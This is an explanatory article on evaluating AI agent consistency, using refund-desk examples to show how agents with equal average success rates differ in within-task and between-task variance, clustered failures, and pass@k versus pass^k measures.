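# Agents with equal average success rates and different reliability

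## Episodes, success rates and three kinds of variation

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by taking actions such as looking things up, running code, changing records and writing to people. Researchers usually rate an agent by its average success rate, the share of its attempts that succeed. Of two agents with the same average, one may fail the same tasks every time, while the other may fail any task occasionally. In this literature, consistency means the degree to which an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.

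An online shop might use an agent to handle refund requests. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for the money back. The agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks the refund policy, perhaps asks a question, and then pays the refund, refuses it, or hands the case to a member of staff. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the loop behind these steps, using another refund dispute as its example. The model writes text, and a surrounding program reads that text as an action, carries it out, and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the case closes.

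Developers call the surrounding program the harness, and it is as much a part of the agent as the model is. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) summarises an experiment by Lewis (2026), who kept the model and the tasks fixed and changed only how the harness managed the text given to the model. Complete solutions on 169 programming tasks rose from 43 to 72. For measurement, an agent is therefore one model in one harness, with one set of tools and settings.

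A *task* is one fixed problem together with a fixed way of judging the result. The cracked kettle is a task if it comes with a specific message, order record and policy, and a check at the end that the shop's database shows one refund of the right amount and no other change. τ-bench, a well-known test of customer-service agents, grades similarly, by comparing the final database with a reference (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026, *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*). An *episode*, or run, is one complete attempt by the agent at one task, and for now it either succeeds or fails. Other authors call this a "sample", "rollout" or "trial". Some also use "run" for a whole pass through a benchmark (a published set of tasks), which can mislead. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that even a full benchmark pass is a single run if the tester attempted each task once.

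An agent's *per-task success probability* is its chance of succeeding at a given task in one episode. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) treats this probability as fixed but not known exactly. Repeating the task produces new outcomes but doesn't change the probability. It measures how difficult the task is for that agent under that grader, so the same task can be hard for one agent and easy for another.

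The *average success rate* is the share of episodes that succeed, averaged over all tasks in a test; papers often write it as pass@1. It depends on the choice of tasks as well as on the agent. Milletarì and Kundu imagine an agent that succeeds with probability 0.2 on one task and 0.8 on another. If the first task appears three times as often as the second, the average is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. With the frequencies reversed, the same agent averages 0.65.

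### Two agents at 70%

Suppose the shop tries two agents on the same 100 refund tasks and both average a 70% success rate. The *fixed-failure agent* always solves the same 70 tasks and never solves the other 30, perhaps because it can't handle orders paid for partly by gift card. The *random-failure agent* has a 70% chance of solving each task in every episode, so it may solve the kettle case on Monday and fail on Tuesday, even though the request is the same. Both are idealisations, and real agents fall somewhere between them.

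A customer who writes once, with a request picked at random from the 100, has a 70% chance of success with either agent, so the average is the right number for that customer. Milletarì and Kundu argue that single-attempt success is a central measure because an agent ought to solve a task without repeated requests. But they add that the average does not capture how consistently the agent solves individual tasks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe almost exactly these two agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. If one agent always fails on the same tasks and another fails on tasks at random, but both fail equally often, their accuracy figures will look alike.

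The difference matters when a customer retries a failed request, which has a fair chance of succeeding with the random-failure agent but will fail again with the fixed-failure agent. For the shop's manager, the fixed-failure agent is easier to work with, because she can learn which 30 requests it fails and send those to staff. She can't make such a list for the random-failure agent. *New Paper*, a plain-language companion to the study by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, describes a reliable coworker as "not right today and wrong tomorrow on the same thing". By that standard the random-failure agent is the unreliable one, though the fixed-failure agent still can't help customers with gift cards.

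### Three meanings of variance

In statistics, variance measures how widely a set of numbers spreads around its mean. Writers on agents use the word for at least three kinds of spread, often without saying which they mean.

One kind of variation is between episodes of a single trained agent with fixed settings. It is the sum of the *within-task variance*, which appears when the agent repeats the same task, and the *between-task variance*, which arises because some tasks are harder for the agent than others. All of the random-failure agent's variation is within tasks, and all of the fixed-failure agent's variation is between tasks.

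Testers also use "variance" to mean their own uncertainty about the average. This uncertainty shrinks as they collect episodes, but the agent's behaviour does not change. After 100 episodes of the random-failure agent, the standard error of its estimated average (the typical size of the estimation error) is about 4.6 percentage points; after 10,000 it is under half a point. By then the tester knows the 70% average almost exactly but still cannot predict the next episode. Uncertainty can also remain when an agent's results do not vary. The fixed-failure agent scores exactly 70 on the shop's 100 tasks every time, yet the shop may have little idea how it would do on requests outside the test. Milletarì and Kundu make this distinction, noting that more attempts can make the estimate of an agent's average on a given benchmark as precise as desired, but cannot correct a set of tasks that misrepresents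 the work.

The third kind of variation is between agents trained by the same recipe from different random seeds. A random seed is the number that initializes a computer's random-number generator, and in training it can affect, for example, the model's starting values and the order of the training data. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka trace concern about this variation to deep reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. Researchers in that field warned in 2018 that such variance made reported improvements hard to interpret. In 2020, Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned one pretrained model 2,100 times, changing only the seed, and got substantially different results. Holding the seed fixed may not be enough to remove the variation, because earlier work reviewed in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that small numerical differences during training produce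 about as much variance as a new seed. For agents that learn to operate a computer, *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) combined improvements of the size that papers typically report with the variance it had measured, and found that a single run was close to chance at showing whether the improvement was positive or negative.

Variation between training seeds doesn't affect a shop that buys one finished agent. The two 70% agents differ in how they behave from one episode to the next, and uncertainty about the average arises only because someone has to measure that behaviour. Papers about finished agents sometimes say "seeds" when they mean repeats. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's two larger experiments, for example, the seed number is just a label that the code never uses.

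### Why the same request can lead to different actions

Language models write text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. For each new token, the model computes a raw score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of token *i* is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens, where T is a setting called the temperature. The program then usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal apply this calculation to a refund agent with four possible next steps, treating each step as a single token for simplicity.

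| Next step | Raw score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At temperature 1, this agent looks up the order in roughly two out of three episodes and immediately turns the customer down in about one in fifty. A different draw can lead an agent to take a different action, which brings back different information and so shapes every later step, whereas in a chat it might change only the wording. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, compared the records of repeated episodes on programming tasks and found that they often diverged within the first few percent of tokens and then followed different solution strategies.

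Hydari and Iqbal point out that a random process can still be repeatable. Two copies of a model will draw the same tokens as long as their input, seed and arithmetic are the same, but outside the laboratory these seldom all stay the same.

The agent's surroundings can change between episodes. The order database has a new entry, a web page has moved, or a tool takes too long to answer. Fixing the seed doesn't prevent these changes. In tests of customer-service agents, a second language model often plays the customer, and it may phrase its complaint differently each time. Sometimes a language model also judges the result. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) isolated the judge's variation by running the judge three times on unchanged records of what the agent had done. The measured success rate varied about as much across these repeated judgments (standard deviations of 0.8 to 0.95 percentage points) as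 across fresh episodes (0.7 to 1.2). These deviations are small, but they show that the judging isn't strictly fixed, and some of an agent's apparent inconsistency may come from the judge.

The more surprising source of variation is arithmetic. Even at temperature zero, where the program always takes the highest-scoring token instead of drawing at random, the same input often gives different outputs. Computers round after each addition, so the order of addition can affect the result. For example, in standard 64-bit arithmetic (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server that hosts a model processes many people's requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can alter the order in which the hardware adds. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this shifts the last digits of the token scores, which can change which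 token scores highest when two are nearly tied. The text after that token then differs too.

Horace He and collaborators argued in September 2025 that batching is the main cause, writing in *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. The load on a server varies with other people's traffic, and they call this the primary reason nearly all hosted models give varying output (quoted in Willison 2025). They also released code that makes the arithmetic independent of batch size. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* reports that serving software has begun to adopt such code, so this source of variation may shrink. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, scores still varied from run to run at temperature zero, in some configurations more than at the usual temperature. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka mention that the provider of a hosted model can also change the build or the routing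 behind the model's name at any time, after which an agent using that model is no longer quite the same.

### One run per task

Bjarnason and colleagues write that most papers compute their success rate from a single run per task, and that single runs have also become standard in model releases and on public leaderboards. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, note that the original paper on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, generated one solution per task. They also found that readers often cannot reconstruct how a published score was produced. Eight agent benchmark papers averaged 0.38 on their disclosure scale, which runs from 0 to 1. Testers use single runs partly to save money. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) cites the cost of paid access to models as its reason for not running more seeds, and reports its supplementary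 experiments from single runs without error bars.

Rabanser and colleagues liken the practice to stress-testing a car once, in perfect weather, and declaring it safe. In one pass through the shop's 100 tasks, the fixed-failure agent at the refund desk succeeds on 70 and the random-failure agent on about 70, so the results don't show which agent is which. Only a second pass over the same tasks would show that the first agent fails the same tasks again while the second fails a different set. In practice, *ComponentBench* (2026) ran one agent twice and got a pass rate of 52.5% both times, although 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome between runs.

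## What an average success rate leaves open

The two refund agents have the same variance as well as the same mean, at least for a single pass-or-fail episode. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, either agent's result on one customer request picked at random is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3. A success is 0.3 above the mean and a failure is 0.7 below it. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21 for both agents.

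The variance of a single result is p(1 − p), where p is the average success rate. Each result is 0 or 1, and squaring doesn't change either number, so the mean of the squared results is also p. Subtracting the square of the mean leaves p − p². The calculation uses only the agent's average, so a tester who publishes a 70% success rate has in effect published the variance of a single result too. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, objects that the error bars in the report on the Llama 3 models add no information because they are a simple function of the accuracy.

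The two refund agents differ in where the 0.21 comes from.

### Variance within tasks and between tasks

An episode on a random task involves two draws: first a task, then an attempt at it. Let pₜ be the agent's success probability on task t. Once the task is fixed, the result has variance pₜ(1 − pₜ), by the same formula as before. The average of this quantity over all tasks is the within-task variance. The probabilities pₜ also differ from one task to another, and their variance is the between-task variance. A standard result called the law of total variance says that the two parts add up to the whole:

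p(1 − p) = average of pₜ(1 − pₜ) + variance of pₜ

For pass-or-fail results, the within-task variance is the average of pₜ(1 − pₜ), which equals p minus the average of pₜ². The between-task variance is the variance of pₜ, which equals the average of pₜ² minus p². They add up to p − p², the total variance. Wang uses the same split but calls the within-task part "prediction variance" and the between-task part "data variance".

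Among ten of the shop's tasks, the fixed-failure agent solves seven with probability 1 and three with probability 0. Its within-task variance is zero because pₜ(1 − pₜ) is zero at both 0 and 1. Its between-task variance is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²)/10 = 0.21. The random-failure agent has pₜ = 0.7 on every task, so its within-task variance is 0.21 and its between-task variance is zero. The table also includes a mixed agent, which always solves five tasks, solves each of four others half the time, and never solves the last.

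| | Fixed-failure agent | Mixed agent | Random-failure agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success probabilities | 7 tasks at 1, 3 at 0 | 5 tasks at 1, 4 at 0.5, 1 at 0 | 10 tasks at 0.7 |
| Within-task variance | 0 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Between-task variance | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Total | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Spread of the score on the same ten tasks (standard deviation) | 0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Spread of the score on ten fresh tasks (standard deviation) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

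### One run, a rerun and fresh tasks

One run per task can't tell the two agents apart, because a single result on a task has no spread.

Adding more tasks doesn't help tell the agents apart if each task is run only once. Suppose the tester draws a thousand tasks at random from a large pool in which the fixed-failure agent can solve 70%. Whichever agent is running, each result is a success with probability 0.7, independently of the others, so any given sequence of passes and fails is equally likely from either agent. The tester's only clue is the content of the tasks. If nearly all the failures involve gift cards, for example, chance is a poor explanation for them.

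A second pass over the same ten tasks is much more informative. The fixed-failure agent scores 7 again. The random-failure agent's score has a variance of 10 × 0.21 = 2.1 and a standard deviation of about 1.4 tasks. It scores 6, 7 or 8 in about 70% of passes and 5 or less in about 15%. For agents between these two extremes, *The Poisson binomial distribution* (2019) gives the variance of the score as n·p(1 − p) minus the sum of (pₜ − p)² over the n tasks. That sum is n times the between-task variance, so the variance of the score is n times the within-task variance. For the mixed agent, it is 2.1 − 1.1 = 1.0. Wassily Hoeffding proved that, for a given average, the score spreads most widely when all the probabilities are equal. So if episodes are independent, no agent with a 70% average has a less repeatable score than the random-failure agent.

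Total scores are still a weak test, because the random-failure agent gets the same total twice in a row about one time in five. Comparing the two passes task by task is a better test. On each task, the chance that this agent succeeds once and fails once is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, so about four of the ten tasks change outcome. The chance that none of the ten changes is below half a percent. For any agent with independent episodes, the expected share of tasks that change is twice the within-task variance. In the two *ComponentBench* passes with a 52.5% pass rate, 17.3% of tasks changed outcome, so the within-task variance is roughly 0.087 out of a total of 0.249, or a little over a third.

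On ten new requests from the large pool, however, the fixed-failure agent's score varies as much as any other agent's, because the draw might include one gift-card order or five. Wang illustrates this with a test of 100 true-or-false questions on which one model gets 50 right and another gets 52. Even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question, the choice of questions gives each score a standard deviation of about 5, so the two-question lead is little evidence that the second model is better.

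The kind of variation that matters depends on the work. Wang gives a driving theory test whose questions are published in advance as an example where the rerun is enough. The same is true for a shop that uses an agent to compile the same ten reports every night, but not for one that answers new customers. Wang also criticises Merrill and colleagues (2026) for building the confidence intervals for Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from reruns alone. Such intervals would have zero width for the fixed-failure agent, even though its score on fresh tasks is uncertain.

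### Where real systems fall

Most measured systems fall between the two extremes. Wang found that models' success probabilities on individual questions fit a U-shaped curve, in which a model solves many questions nearly always, fails many others nearly always, and is erratic on the rest. The curve is a Beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, where p is the model's average success rate. Its variance is p(1 − p)/2, which is half of the total variance, p(1 − p), so half lies between questions and half within them. A model with a 70% average would have 0.105 of each, close to the mixed agent. Wang's data come from tests marked right or wrong, and many of the questions involve no tools or actions, so this even split may not apply to agents.

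Changing a model's settings can also change where the variance comes from. Wang compared pairs of models at two temperatures on CRUXEval, a benchmark of reasoning about code. At 0.2, most of the variance in the difference between two models came from the choice of questions, while at 0.8 most of it came from differences among repeated answers to the same question. The total variance stayed about the same, so a tester who looked only at the total would have missed the change.

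Voice agents seem to be closer to the random-failure agent. *EVA-Bench* (2026) split the variance of several measures by source for a number of models, and the largest source was consistently variation between repeats of the same scenario. Differences between scenarios accounted for only 27 to 31% of the variance in task completion. This share excludes differences between three business domains, so the full between-task share may be somewhat higher.

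The intraclass correlation is the between-task share of the total variance. It is 1 for the fixed-failure agent, 0 for the random-failure agent and 0.52 for the mixed one. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare two evaluations that both have an accuracy of 73%. In the first, the correlation is 0.66, so tasks separate by difficulty and the agent mostly repeats its results. In the second, it is 0.30, and the agent often gets different results on the same task. The total variance is 0.197 in both, but the within-task part is about 0.067 in the first and 0.138 in the second. Two runs would therefore disagree on roughly 13% of tasks in the first evaluation and 28% in the second.

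Intraclass correlations are harder to compare when average success rates differ, because the total variance then differs too. Mustahsan and colleagues ran two search agents 64 times on each of the 26 hardest questions in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The agent built on GPT-4o was right 6.6% of the time, with an intraclass correlation of 0.30. The one built on GPT-5 was right 44.2% of the time, with a correlation of 0.63. Mustahsan and colleagues describe this as a dramatic gain in consistency, but the total variance also rose, from about 0.06 to 0.25. Within-task variance therefore rose from about 0.04 to 0.09. Two runs of the GPT-5 agent on the same question would differ in outcome about twice as often as two runs of the GPT-4o agent, whose results were consistent mainly because it nearly always failed.

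Mustahsan and colleagues note that a low correlation may mean that the agent is inconsistent or that the tasks hardly differ in difficulty. In either case, a fair comparison uses agents with similar averages on the same tasks.

### Failures that cluster in time

The discussion so far assumes that episodes are independent once the task is fixed. Milletarì and Kundu assume the same and leave dependent episodes to future work. In practice, episodes may share a condition that changes over time, such as a slow order database or a new build of the hosted model.

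A clustered-failure agent at the refund desk might solve each request with probability 0.825 on four days out of five, and with probability 0.2 on the fifth, when the order database is slow. Its average success rate is 0.8 × 0.825 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.70. The slow days affect every task equally, so its long-run success rate is 70% on each task. All of its variance is therefore within tasks, as it is for the random-failure agent, so splitting the variance between tasks and repeats can't distinguish the two.

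The difference shows up in daily counts. Suppose the agent handles n requests in a day, and let r be the correlation between the results of any two of them. The variance of the number of successes is the sum of the covariances over all ordered pairs of episodes, where covariance measures how far two results move together. Each of the n episodes, paired with itself, contributes p(1 − p). Each of the n(n − 1) pairs of different episodes contributes r times as much. The total is

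n·p(1 − p)·[1 + (n − 1)·r]

With 20 requests a day and r = 0, the variance is 20 × 0.21 = 4.2, so the standard deviation is 2.0 successes. For the clustered-failure agent, the covariance of two results on the same day equals the variance of the daily success probability, which is 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.825 − 0.2)² = 0.0625. Dividing by 0.21 gives an r of about 0.3. The bracketed factor is then 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, and the standard deviation rises to 5.3. Both agents average 14 successes a day, but the random-failure agent usually gets between 12 and 16, while the clustered-failure agent gets about 16 or 17 on a good day and about 4 on a bad one.

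Even a slight correlation can greatly increase the spread in the number of successes if enough episodes share it. Statisticians call this extra variation overdispersion, and one of their standard examples is the number of girls in a family. *Overdispersed and Markovian Children* (2026) analyses records of families with eight children in nineteenth-century Saxony. The number of girls had a variance of 2.16, where independent births would have given 2.00. By the formula above, the correlation between siblings was about 0.012, which adds 8% to the variance in a family of eight. If 1,000 refund episodes shared that correlation, the standard deviation of the number of successes would rise from about 14 to about 51.

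Ignoring the correlation leads to too much confidence in the average. *Modeling Sums of Exchangeable Binary Variables* (2020) recounts that Pang and Kuk (2005) warned of this in studies where animals from one litter tend to respond alike. Repeated runs of one task also tend to have similar results, because they share the task's difficulty. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each, drawing each task's success probability uniformly between 0 and 1. Treating the 400 results as separate tasks gave a standard error of 0.025 for the population average, while grouping them by task gave 0.073, almost three times as much.

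Failures that cluster in time can also mislead a tester. If the shop runs its whole test on one afternoon, it will measure the clustered-failure agent at about 82% or about 20%, and probably never at its average of 70%. If it runs all the repeats of one task on Monday and all those of the next on Tuesday, a slow Tuesday will make the second task look hard. Spreading the repeats of each task over several days avoids this.

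### Results on a scale

The variance formula p(1 − p) applies only when each result is 0 or 1. Suppose the shop instead scores each episode by the share of the owed refund that reaches the customer. One agent always pays back 70% of the money, perhaps because it wrongly deducts a handling fee. Another pays the full amount in 70% of episodes and nothing in the rest. Both average 0.7, but the variance is 0 for the first agent and 0.21 for the second, so the usual statement that the averages match and the variances differ is correct here.

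For scores between 0 and 1 with average p, the variance is at most p(1 − p). The square of such a score is never larger than the score, so the mean of the squares is at most p, and subtracting p² gives the limit. The variance reaches this limit only when every score is exactly 0 or 1. Pass-or-fail results therefore have the largest variance their average allows, while graded scores with the same average can have any variance from zero up to that limit. Milletarì and Kundu note that the variance of graded results can still be divided into within-task and between-task parts, as long as it is finite. The tester then has to measure the spread on each task, because the average no longer determines it.

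When graded scores are converted to pass or fail, the threshold determines which of these two agents ranks higher. The fee-deducting agent passes every time if the threshold is 0.7 and never if it is 0.8, while the all-or-nothing agent passes 70% of the time at either threshold. Two agents with graded scores can also have the same mean and variance but differ in how often they score very low.

### When the average is enough

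For customers who only want their refund, the average success rate is enough to compare the two agents under certain conditions. Each customer writes once, with a request drawn at random from the same mix as the test, and one request has no effect on another. Every failure is equally harmful, and nobody can retry a request, check the answer or send the case to someone else. The average then gives each customer's chance of getting the refund. As with one run per task, any sequence of successes and failures is as likely from the fixed-failure agent as from the random-failure agent. Daily complaints therefore follow the same distribution, and the shop owner has no reason to prefer either agent.

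Consistency matters mostly when one of these conditions fails. The one-off condition fails for a customer who returns every month with the same request. She needs the agent to succeed every time, so the relevant measure is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. If she can try again after a failure, the relevant measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

The clustered-failure agent's failures are not independent of one another. Suppose the shop gets 20 requests a day and its staff can take over up to ten that fail. More than ten fail on about one day in sixty with the random-failure agent and on one day in five with the clustered-failure agent, although both average six failures a day. The fixed-failure agent can also exceed the staff's limit if similar requests arrive together, for example after a gift-card promotion. Its 70% success rate also depends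 on the mix of requests staying as it was in the test, whereas the random-failure agent succeeds 70% of the time on any mix.

One decision by an agent can also affect the consequences of another when customers compare their answers. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline agent that approves a refund request in three out of five attempts and refuses the identical request in the other two. They point out that the company risks its reputation, and perhaps legal liability, if two passengers in the same circumstances get different answers. The company would have to defend both decisions together, even though each passenger had the same chance of a refund.

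When tasks differ in value, either agent can be the better choice. Suppose the 30 tasks that the fixed-failure agent never solves are worth $300 each and the other 70 are worth $40 each. The fixed-failure agent then fails on tasks worth $9,000 of the $11,800 total, while the random-failure agent fails on $3,540 worth on average. If the 30 unsolved tasks are instead worth $40 each and the rest $300, the fixed-failure agent fails on only $1,200 worth, compared with an average of $6,660 for the random-failure agent. Failures can also differ in kind. Rabanser and colleagues observe that a harmless formatting error and a deleted file lower accuracy equally.

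Rabanser and colleagues distinguish tools that assist a person from agents that act alone. A programmer who reviews every suggestion from a coding assistant can tolerate an inconsistent one, because a bad suggestion is only a nuisance. An unattended agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of its tasks may be unacceptable, even though a 90% average would make it a useful assistant. Staff who can check only some of the cases, or who want to route the hard ones to a person in advance, need to be able to predict where the agent will fail.

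Another objection is that the issue will fade as agents improve. Rabanser and colleagues concede this for perfect accuracy, since an agent that always succeeds is also consistent, but say current agents are far from that point on realistic tests. The variance formula shows how quickly the possible difference shrinks as the average rises. At an average of 70%, up to 42% of tasks can change outcome between two passes. At 90% the limit is 18%, and at 99% it is about 2%. If an agent reaches 99% on the work it will be given, its results will vary little between passes, but the average still doesn't show whether the remaining 1% are minor or serious mistakes.

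## Measuring consistency by repeating tasks

A tester can tell the fixed-failure agent from the random-failure agent only by running the same tasks more than once. If the shop runs each of its 100 refund tasks five times, each task gets a success count from 0 to 5. The fixed-failure agent's counts are all 0 or 5, while most of the random-failure agent's are 3 or 4. Researchers have several formulas for turning such counts into a single number, which don't always rank agents in the same order.

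### At least one success, or nothing but successes

The older measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts at the same task succeeds. It comes from code generation, where a computer can test each attempt automatically. Kulal and colleagues used it in 2019 for systems that turn pseudocode into working programs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used it for Codex, an OpenAI model that writes Python. Codex solved 28.8% of the paper's 164 problems with one attempt at each, and solved 70.2% at least once with 100 attempts at each.

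The second figure is useful only to someone who can pick out the correct attempt. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle, which knows the tests in advance, choose the best of k attempts. For a further-trained version of Codex, most of the gain from repeated attempts depended on having the tests. The model solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt, and at least one of its 100 attempts was correct on 77.5%. When the attempt was chosen without the tests, by highest average log-probability per token, it was correct on 44.5%.

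Retrying is even harder at a refund desk. If the agent pays the customer the wrong amount, the order record changes, so the next attempt is no longer at the same task. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) point out in *τ-bench* that an agent in real use has only one chance to serve the customer. For customer service and similar work, they proposed pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all k attempts at the same task succeed.

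Both measures are averages over tasks. If pₜ is the agent's success probability on task t and its attempts are independent, then

pass^k = average of pₜᵏ

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − pₜ)ᵏ

Both pass^k and pass@k equal the average success rate when k = 1. With k = 5, the fixed-failure agent still scores 0.70 on both, because it gets the same result every time it repeats a task. The random-failure agent has a pass^5 of 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17 and a pass@5 of 1 − 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.998. The mixed agent always solves 50% of its tasks, solves another 40% half the time, and never solves the remaining 10%, so it has a pass^5 of 0.51 and a pass@5 of 0.89.

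No agent with a 70% average success rate can have a lower pass^5 than the random-failure agent, because the curve of pᵏ is convex, meaning that it bends upward. For any convex curve, the average of the values is at least as large as the value at the average. For example, if an agent solves one task with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.5, the average of the squares is (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53, while the square of the average is 0.49. Pass^k is therefore at least pᵏ, where p is the average success rate, and for k above 1 it equals pᵏ only if every task has the same success probability. Pass^k also can't exceed p, since raising a task's success probability to the kth power never increases it. So a 70% average is compatible with any pass^5 from 0.17 to 0.70.

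The original τ-bench results fall well within these limits. An agent built on GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on average, and its pass^8 was about 25%. Its pass^8 would have been 2% if all the tasks had been equally hard for it, and 61% if it had always got the same result on each task. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0 and the simulated customer's to 1, so the customer phrased the same request differently across attempts. Their pass^8 therefore includes the agent's sensitivity to wording, which replaying a fixed message would not measure.

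Repeating tasks can also expose faulty ones. Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked the tasks that had few or no successes. An ambiguous instruction can make an agent fail every time, so consistent failure may come from a mistake in the test rather than from the agent.

### Estimating both measures from a few runs

The tester doesn't know pₜ, only that c out of n runs succeeded. Suppose the cracked-kettle task succeeds in three runs out of five. The five runs form ten different pairs. Both runs succeeded in three of those pairs, which gives an estimate of 0.30 for pass^2. Both runs failed in one pair, which gives an estimate of 1 − 0.1 = 0.90 for pass@2. For groups of k runs the estimates are

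pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The tester calculates the estimate for each task and then averages over tasks. Any group of k different runs is a fair sample of k independent attempts, so the estimates are right on average. Statisticians call such estimates unbiased.

Raising the observed success rate, c/n, to the power k overestimates pass^k on average. For the kettle, this shortcut gives 0.6² = 0.36 instead of 0.30. It amounts to drawing two runs with replacement, which sometimes pairs a run with itself, so that the two results always match. With five runs per task, the shortcut would on average put the random-failure agent's pass^5 at 0.31, when the true value is 0.17. Adding more tasks doesn't help, because the same error occurs on each of them. Chen and colleagues warn against the corresponding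 shortcut for pass@k, which gives an underestimate. It would put this agent's pass@5 at about 0.975 instead of 0.998.

Raising the overall average to the power k is a different mistake, because it ignores the differences between tasks. It gives 0.17 for every agent with a 70% average, including the fixed-failure agent.

The unbiased formulas need at least k runs per task. With exactly k runs, the estimate of pass^k for one task is 1 if every run succeeded and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues considered estimates from only k attempts too noisy, so they generated 200 attempts per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100. A full agent episode usually costs far more than generating a short Python function, and many agent tests use only three runs or one. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026), for example, evaluates models on five benchmarks, running each task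 three times on one benchmark and once on the other four.

### Five repeats and five different tasks

Pass^k applies to repeats of the same task. If the shop receives five different requests, drawn independently from the large pool, the fixed-failure agent solves each with probability 0.7 and all five with probability 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17, the same as the random-failure agent. Its pass^5 of 0.70 is the chance that it succeeds every time for one customer who makes the same request five months in a row. That figure would badly overstate the chance that five different customers all get their refunds.

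Pass^k depends on ability as well as consistency. An agent that solves the same 50% of its tasks every time is perfectly consistent and has a pass^5 of 0.50. An agent that solves each task with probability 0.9 is less consistent, but its pass^5 is higher, at 0.59.

*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ-bench-style customer-service tests to Southeast Asian languages, tries to separate consistency from ability by dividing pass^3 by pass@1. This ratio is the chance that an agent that has just succeeded at a randomly chosen task will also succeed on two more attempts at it. It is 1 for the fixed-failure agent and 0.343/0.7 = 0.49 for the random-failure agent. But an agent that solved every task with probability 0.9 would have a ratio of 0.81, so dividing by the average doesn't fully remove the effect of ability.

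### ShellBench

When a paper gives the average, pass@3 and pass^3 for the same attempts, readers can work out how often exactly one or two of the three attempts succeeded. Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models in *ShellBench* on 100 everyday assistant tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting emails and saved web pages. They ran nearly every model in five harnesses and at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each task in each setting. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average success rate, 62.5%. At least one of its three attempts succeeded in 75.1% of cases (pass@3), and all three succeeded in 48.8% (pass^3).

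By subtraction, all three attempts failed in 24.9% of cases, and the results were mixed in the remaining 26.3%. In a mixed case, two of the three pairs of attempts disagree, so two attempts at the same task disagreed 26.3% × 2/3 = 17.5% of the time. The within-task variance is half of that, about 0.088. The total variance is 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234, so the between-task variance is 0.147, or 63% of the total.

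The same arithmetic applies to *E-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use several tools in succession to change records in software products. Kimi-K3, the strongest model tested, had an average success rate of 73.79%. It succeeded at least once in three attempts on 87.62% of tasks and all three times on 58.82%.

| | Average | All three succeed | Mixed results | All three fail | Between-task share of variance |
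|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, *ShellBench* | 62.5% | 48.8% | 26.3% | 24.9% | 63% |
| Kimi-K3, *E-Bench* | 73.8% | 58.8% | 28.8% | 12.4% | 50% |
| Imagined agent that solves every task with probability 0.625 | 62.5% | 24.4% | 70.3% | 5.3% | 0% |

Both models fall between the fixed-failure and random-failure extremes. Astra is somewhat closer to the fixed-failure end, but the tasks differ too, so the table can't show which model is more consistent.

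Astra's figures average over 15 agents, because a model in a different harness or at a different effort level is a different agent. Astra passed 65.3% of attempts in the harness called Pi and 55.4% in Claude Code. A task that it solves in one harness and fails in another adds to what the calculation counts as between-task variance. Three successes don't prove that an agent always solves a task, since an agent with a 0.9 probability of success will succeed three times in a row 73% of the time. The share of tasks that Astra would solve every time is therefore probably lower than 49%. The variance calculation doesn't have this problem, because it uses only agreement between pairs of attempts.

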